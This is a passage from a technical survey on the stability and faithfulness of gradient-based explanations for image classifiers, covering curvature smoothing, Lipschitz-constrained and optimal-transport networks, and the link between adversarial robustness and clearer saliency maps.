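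They repeated this on 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six explanation methods. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals, but their explanations closely resembled the targets. The predicted class never changed, and the network's output typically moved by about 0.001. Three other network designs were just as easy to manipulate.

They explain this geometrically. The inputs that share a given output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot, even though the output stays the same. They proved that this direction can change by at most the surface's greatest curvature times the length of the path along it. A curved path can be much longer than the straight-line distance, so two inputs that look identical may be far apart along the surface.

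### Lowering the curvature

ReLU's kink has no finite curvature. Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU with the formula

(1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx))

where a larger β makes the bend sharper. A single softplus unit with weight w has a slope of at most |w| and a second derivative of at most βw²/4. If w = 1, the Lipschitz constant is 1 for any β, but the limit on the second derivative is 0.25 when β = 1 and 25 when β = 100.

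In a deep softplus network, the bound on the curvature is β times a number that depends on the sizes of the weight matrices. Limiting the weights of a network with a smooth activation function therefore limits how fast both its outputs and its gradients can change. In a ReLU network, it limits only how fast the outputs can change.

Dombrowski and co-authors kept the original ReLU network for predictions and computed the explanation from a softplus copy with β of about 1. Using the copy largely undid the manipulation, and the softplus explanations were also harder to attack directly. The method needs one forward and backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy of the input.

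SmoothGrad also lowers curvature. Wang and colleagues proved that, with unlimited noisy copies, it gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. If the absolute value of the model's output is at most F and the noise has standard deviation σ, the explanation's Lipschitz constant is at most 2F/σ². In the sine example, noise with σ = 0.03 reduces the steepest slope from 1 to about 0.011 because the upward and downward slopes nearly cancel.

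Tests on a pretrained ResNet50 measured how far an attack could change the direction of an explanation. The results for four attack strengths were combined into one score, where 0 means no change. Ordinary saliency maps scored 0.93 and SmoothGrad scored 0.49. On the smaller images of CIFAR-10, the scores were 0.70 and 0.62, so SmoothGrad helped much less.

*Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) averages an attribution over every input within a distance r and proves a minimum for the cosine of the angle between the averages at two nearby inputs. A cosine of 1 means the averages point in the same direction. The minimum depends on the length of the average relative to M, the greatest length any single attribution can have. For a saliency map, the Lipschitz constant can serve as M. Rescaling the scores multiplies both lengths by the same factor, so it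 can't improve the guarantee.

The guarantee requires averaging over a very wide area because it depends on how much the two averaging areas overlap, and in high dimensions even slightly shifted balls barely overlap. For an input with 3,072 values, the guaranteed cosine is at most 0.45 when averaging over 10 times the permitted change. Averaging over 100 times the permitted change raises this to 0.92, but the explanation then describes a region much larger than the input itself.

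Another option is to train the network itself to have lower curvature. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue measures how quickly the gradient changes in the direction where it changes fastest. Wang and colleagues penalised an approximation of this value during training. They compared the result with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, and with an earlier method that directly penalises changes in Integrated Gradients. The table shows how much an attack changed the direction of the explanations on CIFAR-10; lower scores are better.

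| Training method | Accuracy | Saliency map | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Penalty on curvature | 81.2% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Adversarial training | 82.9% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Penalty on changes in Integrated Gradients | 49.5% | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The last method gave by far the most stable explanations, but it made the classifier wrong about half the time. Adversarial training stabilised Integrated Gradients almost as well as the curvature penalty did, even though it doesn't target curvature. In practice, making a network's outputs steadier can also make its gradients steadier, although a small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee this. The curvature penalty doesn't guarantee it either, because it acts only at the training images.

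### Guarantees about hidden features

A Lipschitz bound can also limit how much a model's output changes when parts of the input are hidden. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) studies explanations that select the most important patches of an image. In one example, a network recognised a goldfish from the quarter of the image that SHAP ranked highest, but revealing one more patch changed its answer to axolotl, a kind of salamander. The selected patches were therefore a poor explanation of why the network classified the image as a goldfish.

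An explanation is stable here if the predicted class stays the same whichever other patches one adds to the selection. Checking this directly is infeasible because, if an explanation selects 16 of 64 patches, there are 2^48 (about 280 trillion) combinations of the remaining 48 to test.

Their method, multiplicative smoothing, makes the classifier less sensitive to any single patch. It runs the classifier on many copies of the image, keeps each patch in a copy with probability λ, and averages the predicted probabilities. Suppose someone reveals one more patch. With probability 1 − λ, the method deletes that patch anyway and the classifier's output is the same as before. The average probability of a class can therefore change by at most λ for each patch revealed or hidden. If the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by a gap g, the prediction can't change until the number of patches reaches

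r = g / (2λ)

With λ = 1/8 and a gap of 0.6, r is 2.4, so adding any two patches to the explanation leaves the prediction unchanged. The same formula limits how many unselected patches one can remove from the full image with the same guarantee.

Deleting patches independently would require an impractical number of copies for an exact average. Xue and colleagues instead delete patches in a coordinated pattern that keeps each patch with the right probability, so 64 copies are enough. The smoothed classifier also makes the predictions, so the explanation describes the model in use.

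These guarantees fall well short of showing that the selected patches are enough by themselves. The gap can't exceed 1, so with λ = 1/8 the guarantee covers changes to at most four of the 64 patches. To cover every way of adding to a selection of 16, both guarantees would have to extend to 24 patches, which requires λ to be at most 1/48. The classifier would then receive little more than one patch of the image on average. Xue and colleagues describe extensions that cover more of the image. Their attacks on the smoothed model suggest that explanations are more stable than the guarantee implies, often holding under changes to as much as half the image.

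Stronger smoothing also lowers accuracy, because the classifier receives less of each image. The loss was larger for ResNet50 than for the transformers tested. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) address both problems in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* by replacing the all-or-nothing guarantee with a probabilistic one called soft stability, which they can certify from samples for any classifier and attribution method. They found that mild smoothing then balances accuracy and stability better than the heavy smoothing of earlier methods.

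### Stable explanations of unstable models

Researchers disagree about whether instability is a fault of the explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that a saliency map is correct both before and after their attack, because the network's slopes differ at the two inputs. In their view, the network itself is fragile. A method that produced the same map for both inputs would hide that fragility from the user.

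Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola base their argument on how people use explanations. Someone who learns why a model refused one applicant will probably apply the lesson to similar applicants, which doesn't work if the explanation is valid only for the first applicant. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that the explanation may even need to be more stable than the model if the user wants to understand the thing being modelled.

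Much of this disagreement depends on the size of the change the user has in mind. In the sine example, the slope at x = 0 is 1. Increasing x by 0.001 raises the output by almost exactly 0.001, but increasing x by 0.1 lowers the output by about 0.005, although the slope predicts a rise of 0.1. The SmoothGrad slope of 0.011 is much closer for the large step but almost 100 times too small for the small one. A developer looking for adversarial weaknesses needs the slope at x = 0, while someone comparing two ordinary cases is better off with the SmoothGrad slope.

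The softplus method raises a more serious concern about faithfulness, because it explains a network that did not make the decision. If a doctor uses a ReLU network's diagnosis with a softplus map, the map highlights the region that affected the softplus network's output. The two networks may agree closely, but a stable map is not evidence that they do. Lowering the curvature during training avoids this problem because the same network produces both the prediction and the explanation.

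Real models are also rarely stable or unstable everywhere. Khan and colleagues contrast their probabilistic measure with Tan and Tian's independent 2023 work, which divides classifiers into robust and non-robust ones. A lending model might treat most applicants smoothly but change abruptly for a few near a threshold. An explanation method that varied little from case to case could then be accurate for most applicants but misleading for those few.

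Khan and colleagues' results suggest that the most stable method is often not the most faithful. They compared SHAP and LIME on four datasets, reporting astuteness and a faithfulness score, which measures how much the prediction changes when someone alters the features the explanation ranks as important. These are the results for neural networks (higher is better on both measures).

| Dataset | SHAP astuteness | LIME astuteness | SHAP faithfulness | LIME faithfulness |
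|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 0.198 | 0.379 | 0.320 | 0.250 |
| Home equity loans | 0.130 | 0.506 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| COMPAS | 0.276 | 0.515 | 0.274 | 0.232 |
| Adult income | 0.085 | 0.206 | 0.53 | 0.670 |

LIME was more astute than SHAP on all four datasets but more faithful on only one. When Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with logistic regression, the more astute method was less faithful on three of the four datasets. The astuteness scores use the same range of λ for both methods, so they partly reflect the different sizes of SHAP and LIME values. Still, choosing by astuteness alone would have meant picking the less faithful method in five of the eight comparisons.

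## Image classifiers whose gradients show how to change the class

In experiments on images, networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 have often had clearer and more consistent saliency maps than ordinary networks, even though this limit doesn't stop the gradient from changing abruptly. For one training loss, there is also a theoretical reason to expect such maps. In an ideal network trained with that loss, the gradient gives the direction of the smallest change to an image that would change its class.

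### Explanations that agree across networks

*How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux et al., 2020) compares explanations from networks trained on slightly different data. If a network has learned that pandas have black patches around their eyes, the saliency map for a photograph of a panda should highlight those patches whether or not the photograph was in the training set.

They divided each dataset into five parts and trained five networks, leaving out a different part each time. For every image, they compared the explanation from the network that had not trained on it with those from the four that had. The distance between two explanations was 1 minus the absolute value of the rank correlation between their pixel scores, so it was 0 if both ranked the pixels in the same order.

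Their first score, MeGe (mean generalizability), uses the images that both networks classified correctly. It equals 1/(1 + average distance), so a higher score means more similar explanations. The second score, ReCo (relative consistency), also uses images that only one of the two networks got right. If one network is right about a picture and the other is wrong, an identical map for both can't account for the difference. ReCo therefore looks for a threshold distance and computes

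(share of pairs below it where both networks were right) + (share of pairs above it where only one was right) − 1

at the threshold that gives the highest result. A score of 1 means that the explanations always differed more when the networks disagreed.

To test the scores, Fel and colleagues damaged networks by adding noise to their weights or training them on wrong labels. Both scores fell, while a standard faithfulness score hardly changed. An explanation can be faithful to a bad network, so faithfulness doesn't prove that the network learned a general rule.

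They then compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10. These are the ReCo scores.

| Explanation method | ResNet-18 | 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The four methods that use gradients with respect to pixels improved most. Grad-CAM, which instead uses gradients with respect to the features in the last convolutional layer, barely changed, and its variant Grad-CAM++ got worse. MeGe also rose for every method except Grad-CAM++.

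The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound, because the 1-Lipschitz network was much shallower than ResNet-18, with only three convolutional layers and one final layer. The two were about equally accurate, but shallower networks may have more similar explanations even without the bound. ReCo's premise is also debatable, since two networks might both rely on an animal's face and still disagree about whether it is a cat or a dog.

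Fel and colleagues report a MeGe of 0.45 for ResNet-18's saliency maps, but the distance they describe can't exceed 1, so MeGe can't fall below 0.5. They can't have used both the formula and the distance exactly as described, so the direction of the differences between the published scores is more informative than their size.

### Pairing one class with another

The theoretical argument comes from optimal transport, the mathematics behind the earth mover's distance. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) describes a transport plan as a way to turn one pile of sand into another by deciding where each grain goes. The optimal plan has the lowest total cost. For a classifier, the piles are the two classes and the grains are individual images.

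Suppose each image has two features, with two cats at (0, 0) and (0, 3) and two dogs at (4, 0) and (4, 3). Pairing each cat with the dog straight across from it gives two distances of 4. Pairing them diagonally gives two distances of 5, so the optimal plan pairs them straight across, at an average distance of 4.

This average also limits how much a function f with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can separate the two classes. Its outputs for a cat and a dog that are 4 apart can differ by at most 4, so its average output for cats can exceed its average for dogs by at most 4. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem guarantees that some such function reaches the limit. Here f(x) = 2 − x₁ does, because it equals 2 for both cats and −2 for both dogs.

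To reach the limit, f must fall at the maximum rate of 1 all the way from each cat to its dog. The gradient can't be longer than 1, and its slope along a line equals its full length only if it lies along that line. It therefore has to lie along the line between the paired animals. In the example the gradient is (−1, 0), which points away from the dogs because moving away from them raises the cat score. Moving 4 units against the gradient takes the first cat to its partner:

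(0, 0) − 4 · (−1, 0) = (4, 0)

### The loss, term by term

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, used this idea to train classifiers. They label the two classes y = +1 and y = −1 and use the sign of f(x) as the decision. The network's Lipschitz constant can't exceed 1, and training minimizes the hinge-Kantorovich–Rubinstein (hKR) loss:

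(average f over the negative class) − (average f over the positive class) + λ · (average of max(0, m − y · f(x)))

The first two terms push the classes' average scores apart, as in the example with cats and dogs. The last term, the hinge loss, penalizes every case whose score is not on the correct side of zero by at least the margin m. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty. A 1-Lipschitz network trained with the hKR loss is called an optimal transport network, or OTNN.

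An example with one feature shows why the hinge loss is necessary. Let the negative cases be −3 and −1 and the positive cases 1 and 9. The class averages are −2 and 5, so the average scores can differ by at most 7, and every function f(x) = x + c achieves this difference. The first two terms therefore don't determine c. Putting the cutoff halfway between the averages gives f(x) = x − 1.5, which misclassifies the positive case at 1. Serrurier and colleagues found the same problem with two interlocking crescents of points that are easy to separate.

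With m = 0.5, the hinge loss is zero only if c lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and all these functions classify every case correctly. The simplest is f(x) = x.

### From the gradient to the boundary

In a later paper, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, stated two results about a function f that minimizes the loss exactly. Both hold with probability 1:

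- If the transport plan pairs an image x with an image z of the other class, then z = x − t · ∇f(x) for some number t, which is positive for the positive class and negative for the negative class.
- If the gap between the classes is large enough compared with the margin, then x − f(x) · ∇f(x) lies on the decision boundary, and no other point on the boundary is closer to x.

The second result follows because f changes at a rate of exactly 1 along the line to the partner. If f(x) is 9, the score reaches zero after 9 units. This distance equals the certified radius, so no other direction reaches the boundary in a shorter distance. For f(x) = x, the formula moves the input 9 to the boundary at 9 − 9 · 1 = 0, and the input −3 to the same boundary at −3 − (−3) · 1 = 0.

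The 2022 paper states the condition on the gap too loosely. It says the classifier makes no errors if the margin is less than twice the gap. In the one-feature example the gap is 2, so this condition allows a margin of m = 3. But with that margin, f(x) = x and f(x) = x − 1.5 both reach the lowest possible loss, and the second function misclassifies the case at 1. The 2020 paper by Serrurier and colleagues rules this out by requiring the gap to be more than twice the margin.

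Even at the exact minimum, the gradient shows where the decision changes, but not which example beyond that point is the partner or how far away it is. Pairing 9 with −3 and 1 with −1 gives distances of 12 and 2, while pairing 9 with −1 and 1 with −3 gives 10 and 4. Both plans total 14, so the partner of 9 could be either negative case.

The partner may not be the nearest example either, although *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the gradient as pointing towards the closest real example of another class. The closest negative case to both 1 and 9 is −1, but each plan pairs it with only one of them. With more features, the partner can lie in a different direction from the closest example.

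The hinge loss can also change the transport plan. Serrurier and colleagues proved in 2020 that, with m = 1, the hKR loss corresponds to a transport problem in which each case can count for up to 1 + λ times its usual weight. The extra weight goes to close pairs from opposite classes, which are the hardest to separate. The experiments on faces used λ = 20, so some faces could count up to 21 times as much as in ordinary optimal transport.

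### How close trained networks come

A trained network only approximates the minimum, and adversarial attacks are one way to test how closely. If the gradient pointed straight at the nearest part of the boundary, a single step along it would be the best possible attack. Serrurier and colleagues tested this on networks that detect glasses in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, by comparing a one-step attack (FGSM) with two that search over many steps. The table shows the networks' accuracy under each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

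| Network and length of the change | One step (FGSM) | Repeated steps (PGD) | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport, 2 | 87.4% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| Optimal transport, 5 | 64.0% | 69.8% | 56.4% |
| Adversarially trained, 2 | 90.5% | 82.0% | 32.1% |
| Adversarially trained, 5 | 83.0% | 61.4% | 13.2% |

For small changes to the optimal transport network's input images, searching for a direction worked no better than following the gradient, as the theory predicts. For larger changes, the Carlini–Wagner attack found directions that the gradient missed. The adversarially trained network was much further from the ideal, because the one-step attack revealed almost none of its vulnerability.

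Other work uses the hKR loss to make a network's output a distance. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) trains a network to separate normal data from surrounding artificial points. It proves that, with suitable artificial points, the ideal output approximates the distance to the edge of the normal data, with opposite signs inside and outside. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) applies the same loss to geometric shapes. For a point x and a network f, x − f(x) · ∇f(x) should be the nearest point on the shape's surface. This is much easier to check than whether an image lies on the boundary between cats and dogs.

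### Tests on clothes, faces and ImageNet

For the 2022 paper, Serrurier and colleagues trained optimal transport networks on four datasets: FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes in ten classes), CelebA (using 22 yes-or-no labels), photographs of cats and dogs, and ImageNet. They compared these constrained networks, which used orthogonal layers and GroupSort, with unconstrained networks of similar design, which used ReLU and batch normalisation, a rescaling step.

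They measured faithfulness by replacing random groups of pixels, a fifth of the image at a time, with noise. The score is the correlation between the replaced pixels' importance in the explanation and the drop in the network's output. For stability, they compared an image's explanation with those of slightly altered copies and reported 1 minus the rank correlation. These are the results for saliency maps.

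| Dataset | Faithfulness, OTNN | Faithfulness, unconstrained | Instability, OTNN | Instability, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| CelebA (moustache) | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

On every dataset, the OTNN's saliency map was more faithful than the explanations from any of the five methods tested on the unconstrained network. The result held when the pixels were replaced with zeros instead of noise. The maps were also less cluttered, at least on faces, where they compressed to image files of 9.5 kilobytes instead of 16.8.

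The scores are still low in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.24 means the map accounts for about 6% of the variation in how much the output drops. An instability of 0.60 on ImageNet corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.40 between the maps of nearly identical images, compared with 0.26 for the unconstrained network. For cats and dogs, the difference in faithfulness was very small.

Other explanation methods did not always benefit. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM was less faithful for the OTNN (0.029) than for the unconstrained network (0.046). Serrurier and colleagues conclude that saliency maps and SmoothGrad are equivalent for OTNNs, so averaging over noisy copies is unnecessary. The two methods did score similarly on CelebA (0.244 and 0.248), but they can't be equivalent on ImageNet, where saliency maps scored 0.240 and SmoothGrad scored only 0.001 on the same network.

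The results also depend on the choice of test. In one alternative, the experimenter starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in order of importance, and a good explanation makes the score rise quickly. On CelebA, the OTNN's saliency map ranked last of six methods in this test.

Another experiment used BlockMNIST, where each picture contains a handwritten digit and a meaningless block. More than 40% of the most important pixels for an unconstrained network fell in the block, compared with fewer than 1% of the top 5% of pixels for an OTNN. But an adversarially trained network did just as well as the OTNN, so the result is not specific to a Lipschitz bound or to optimal transport.

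### Agreement with people, and the cost in accuracy

Serrurier and colleagues also compared saliency maps with ClickMe, a dataset that records which parts of ImageNet photographs people consider important for recognising the object. In this comparison, a score of 1 means a map matches people's choices as well as those choices match one another.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with people |
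|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76% | 0.33 |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 74.8% | 0.33 |
| ResNet50, trained to match people's maps | 77% | 0.44 |
| OTNN | 67% | 0.54 |
| OTNN with twice as many parameters | 70% | 0.57 |

The OTNNs outscored all of the more than 100 other networks compared, including one trained specifically to agree with people. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

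These networks reached 67% to 70% accuracy and took three to six times as long to train as the unconstrained network, which reached about 75%. They were still much more accurate than LipNeXt, which reached 57%. This is probably because their ImageNet loss used a margin of only 0.05, on pixel values that had not been scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The loss therefore rewarded decisions that stay the same over a very short distance, while LipNeXt's training required a longer one.

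Accuracy on faces was sometimes worse than the averages suggest. The CelebA results in the faithfulness table are for the moustache label, which applies to about 4% of faces. The OTNN detected 86% of the moustaches but also reported one on 24% of the faces without a moustache. Only about one in eight of the faces it labelled as having a moustache had one. A faithful map of this classifier is therefore not a reliable guide to what a moustache looks like, though it may help explain why the classifier is so often wrong.

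### What the altered images show

The most direct use of the theory is to change an image along the gradient and see what changes. In 2020, Serrurier and colleagues altered face photographs just enough to cross the decision boundary. For the OTNN, the changes were visible and made sense. Marks appeared around the eyes and at the top of the nose on faces without glasses, and the frames began to fade on faces with glasses. For an adversarially trained network, the change that altered the decision was barely detectable.

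In 2022 they used the formula

x − t · f(x) · ∇f(x)

and added moustaches and hats, or opened and closed mouths. The pictures can also reveal what a classifier ignores. For one cat, the gradient mainly changed the colour of the eyes and the size of the nose, which suggested to Serrurier and colleagues that the network relied on these features and had no complete concept of a cat.

Many of these pictures show the direction of the change clearly but exaggerate how much change the classifier needs. In theory t = 1 is enough to reach the boundary, but the face pictures use values such as 5, 10 and 20. Part of the excess may make up for gradients shorter than 1 in trained networks. If the gradient has length 1, a picture made with t = 10 is ten times as far from the original as the boundary is.

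The method did not produce convincing pictures on ImageNet. Serrurier and colleagues suggest that it is hard to define a transport plan for every pair of the 1,000 classes. They still created recognisable patterns for classes such as goldfish and butterflies by starting from noise and following the gradient.

The theorem also applies less directly when there are many classes. Each class has its own output, trained to separate that class from all the others, and the network chooses the class with the highest output. Béthune and colleagues point out that the decision boundary is therefore no longer where a single output equals zero. Suppose the outputs for "cat" and "dog" are 3 and 2. Following the cat gradient until the cat output reaches zero would probably go well past the point where the dog output becomes higher. The shortest path to that point also depends on the dog gradient. For ImageNet,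 Serrurier and colleagues also used a different loss, which gives more weight to the strongest competing classes, so training no longer minimizes the loss in the theorem.

### Whether a transport partner is a counterfactual

Serrurier and colleagues call the altered images counterfactual explanations. The term clearly fits in one sense, because an altered image that crosses the boundary shows a change that would have led to a different decision. They also draw a stronger connection, based on work by De Lara and colleagues, between transport plans and causal counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened if something in the world had been different.

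De Lara and colleagues wanted an alternative to changing one feature and keeping the rest fixed. If only sex is changed, a man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg becomes a woman of the same height and weight, which is an unusual combination. A transport plan instead pairs men with women so that the partners' heights and weights are distributed as they are among real women. De Lara and colleagues proved that optimal transport gives the same answers as some causal models, including those in which all effects are linear and additive.

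Their proof is for squared distances, whereas the hKR loss uses plain distances. In the one-feature example, pairing 1 with −3 and 9 with −1 gives a total squared distance of 16 + 100 = 116, and the other pairing gives 4 + 144 = 148. The first plan is therefore the only optimal one, and it keeps the cases in order. With plain distances the two plans tie at 14, so the proof can't show that the partner in an hKR plan is the causal counterfactual.

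Later work has weakened the connection further. De Lara and Ganassali (2025), in *What is a good matching of probability measures?*, stress that infinitely many transport maps can connect the same two continuous distributions, and that data from the two groups can't establish which one matches the causes. In the kind of causal model they study, going from group A to B and then to C must also give the same result as going from A to C directly. Optimal transport maps can violate this requirement, and then no such model fits them. *Transport for Conditional Sampling* (2026) likewise rejects these maps as counterfactual models when there are several groups and several features, but accepts them for other purposes, such as bounding some counterfactual quantities.

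The gradient for removing a moustache could also make a face look more feminine, which shaving would not do. About 58% of the CelebA training faces lack the label "male", and 96% lack the label "moustache". If nearly everyone with a moustache is a man, about 60% of the faces without one belong to women. An ordinary transport plan has to use all the faces without moustaches equally, so it would pair most of the men who have moustaches with women.

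## Whether the bound is what makes gradients clearer

A small Lipschitz constant can't by itself make a saliency map clearer. Rescaling an ordinary network's scores can give it a constant of 1, but this only shrinks every value in its saliency map by the same factor. If networks built with a constant of at most 1 have clearer maps, the cause must be how the limit affects training, or another difference between them and ordinary networks.

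### Clearer gradients without a guaranteed bound

Other ways of training also produce clearer gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to minimize

loss + λ · ‖∇ₓ loss‖²

where ∇ₓ loss contains the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. Like other gradient penalties, this one guarantees no Lipschitz bound. They trained the same small convolutional network with and without it on images of digits and letters. The penalized network's gradients looked smoother and made more intuitive sense, but they offered no measurement of this.

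In a pilot study, 11 people each looked at 30 images that an attack had altered until the network classified them as a different digit, called the target. The participants weren't told the original digit and named the two digits they found most plausible.

| Images and response | Ordinary network | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits: target chosen as most plausible | 2.0% | 16.4% |
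| Handwritten digits: mistake counted as reasonable | 26.0% | 41.8% |
| House numbers: target chosen as most plausible | 40.0% | 46.3% |
| House numbers: mistake counted as reasonable | 63.3% | 81.5% |

A mistake counted as reasonable if the participant found the target plausible or saw no plausible digit, so unrecognizable pictures also counted as reasonable mistakes. The p-values for the differences in reasonable mistakes were 0.07 and 0.08, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. Participants did not rate any saliency maps.

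Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, has a similar effect. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found that the gradients of networks trained this way followed edges and other visible features, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. They judged the pictures by eye and called the experiments exploratory. Ross and Doshi-Velez had seen only a slight improvement from adversarial training, perhaps because they used a weaker one-step attack.

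Tsipras and colleagues also altered images by following the gradient much further than in training. The results often looked like members of another class. For photographs from a reduced version of ImageNet, they allowed changes 40 times as large as in training.

A guaranteed Lipschitz bound is not necessary for clearer gradients, which have also appeared with less common training methods. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) reports less noisy maps from a network that learns features resistant to attack. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) describes adversarial training against changes to the saliency map, which improved the maps even for unaltered images.

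### Many faint features or one clear one

Tsipras and colleagues analysed a simple classification problem that suggests why resistance to attack might change the gradient. Suppose one clear feature has the right sign in 95% of cases, while each of 10,000 faint features leans towards the right class by only 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages the faint features is right 99.9% of the time, but its accuracy falls to 0.1% if an attacker shifts every faint feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. A classifier that uses only the clear feature keeps its 95% accuracy under the same attack.

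The averaging classifier's gradient is spread evenly over 10,000 features and is zero at the clear feature, while the other classifier's gradient is nonzero only at the clear feature. Both gradients correctly describe their classifiers, but a person would find the second much easier to read. Training for resistance to attack made the explanation clearer by producing a classifier that works differently, and this classifier is less accurate on unaltered cases.

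The example also depends on how one measures distance. In the maximum norm, a shift of about 0.03 is typically enough to reverse the averaging classifier's decision, compared with 1 for the clear feature. But shifting 10,000 features by 0.03 each is a distance of 3 in the 2-norm, so the averaging classifier is more robust by that measure. Orthogonal layers impose a Lipschitz limit in the 2-norm, which would not favour the clear feature here. Tsipras and colleagues saw clear gradients on real images after training with either norm, so this example can't be the full explanation.

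### Distance from the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proposed that maps look clearer because the gradient starts to resemble the image. They measured the resemblance between an image x and the gradient of the winning class's score f with

α(x) = |x · ∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

which they called alignment. It is largest when the image and the gradient point in the same or exactly opposite directions, and rescaling the scores doesn't change it.

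For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, alignment equals the distance from the image to the decision boundary. Take an image with two pixels, x = (1, 2). If the classifier's weights are (3, 4), the score is 11 and the gradient has length 5, so the distance and the alignment are both 2.2. With weights (4, −3), the score is −2 and both are 0.4. The first classifier is therefore harder to fool at this image, and its gradient looks more like the image.

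A constant term breaks the equality. If the first classifier subtracts 10 from its score, the image is only 0.2 from the boundary, but the alignment is still 2.2. ReLU networks without constant terms keep a version of the equality, using the difference between the two leading classes' scores and a linear estimate of the distance. For networks with constant terms, Etmann and colleagues proved

estimated distance ≤ alignment + |constant part| / ‖gradient‖

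where all the terms on the right refer to that difference in scores. The inequality forces alignment to grow with distance only if the constant part is small.

To test this, they trained 16 networks on handwritten digits and fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet at seven penalty strengths, using the same kind of gradient penalty as Ross and Doshi-Velez. On ImageNet, networks with a larger median distance to the decision boundary also had a higher median alignment between image and gradient. But within each network, images farther from the boundary did not have visibly higher alignment. The product x · ∇f(x) was negative about as often as positive, so the gradient often resembled a photographic negative of the image.

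On the digits, alignment and distance were closely related across images, but the median alignment stopped rising once the median distance reached about 2.4. At about the same point, the linear part fell from nearly all of the score difference to less than half. On ImageNet, the linear part rose from about 40% of the score difference to almost 100% as the penalty increased. Etmann and colleagues concluded that the link between robustness and alignment is strongest where a network behaves almost linearly.

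They mention that Anil and colleagues had already seen clear maps in Lipschitz-constrained networks in 2018, and they suggest that the clarity was a side effect of robustness.

### Gradients as a model of the data

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, questioned whether the gradient of a class score describes the decision at all. Most classifiers turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. If the scores for "cat" and "dog" are 3 and 2, the probability of "cat" is 73%. Adding 50 times the brightness of one corner pixel to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged for every image, but it may make that pixel the brightest point in both saliency maps.

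A Lipschitz bound restricts this kind of change, because the added function uses up some of the permitted slope. If the full list of C scores has a constant of at most L in the 2-norm, the average of the class gradients can't be longer than L/√C, which is about 0.03L for 1,000 classes. If the limit applies to each score separately, the average can be as long as L. Taking the gradient of the difference between two scores also avoids the problem, without any bound. The problem can't arise in a two-class optimal transport network, which has only one score.

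Srinivas and Fleuret asked why ordinary gradients show any recognizable structure. One can treat a class score as the log probability, up to a constant, of an image among pictures of that class. The gradient then points towards a more typical picture of the class. They suggested that gradients are clearer when this implicit model of the data is more accurate.

To test this, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 in four ways, including score matching, which improves the implicit model, and anti-score-matching, which makes it worse. They then started from random inputs, followed the gradient to generate images of each class, and counted how many a separate classifier recognized.

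| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The gradient penalty did best, although it is only meant to flatten the network. Srinivas and Fleuret did not determine why it did best. The architecture was the same throughout, so the differences must come from training.

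In another test, they used each network's saliency maps to choose the least important pixels and replaced them with the image's average colour. The ordinary network classified the altered images more accurately when the maps came from the score-matched or gradient-penalized network than when they came from its own gradients. The other networks' maps contain no information about the ordinary network's weights, so their success suggests that the test partly measures how well a map locates the object in the picture, regardless of which network it is meant to explain.

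### Changes that leave the range of natural images

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a reason why flattening a network could make its gradients clearer. Natural images form a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Some small changes to an image, such as making an ear slightly longer, keep it on the surface, while random noise mostly moves it off.

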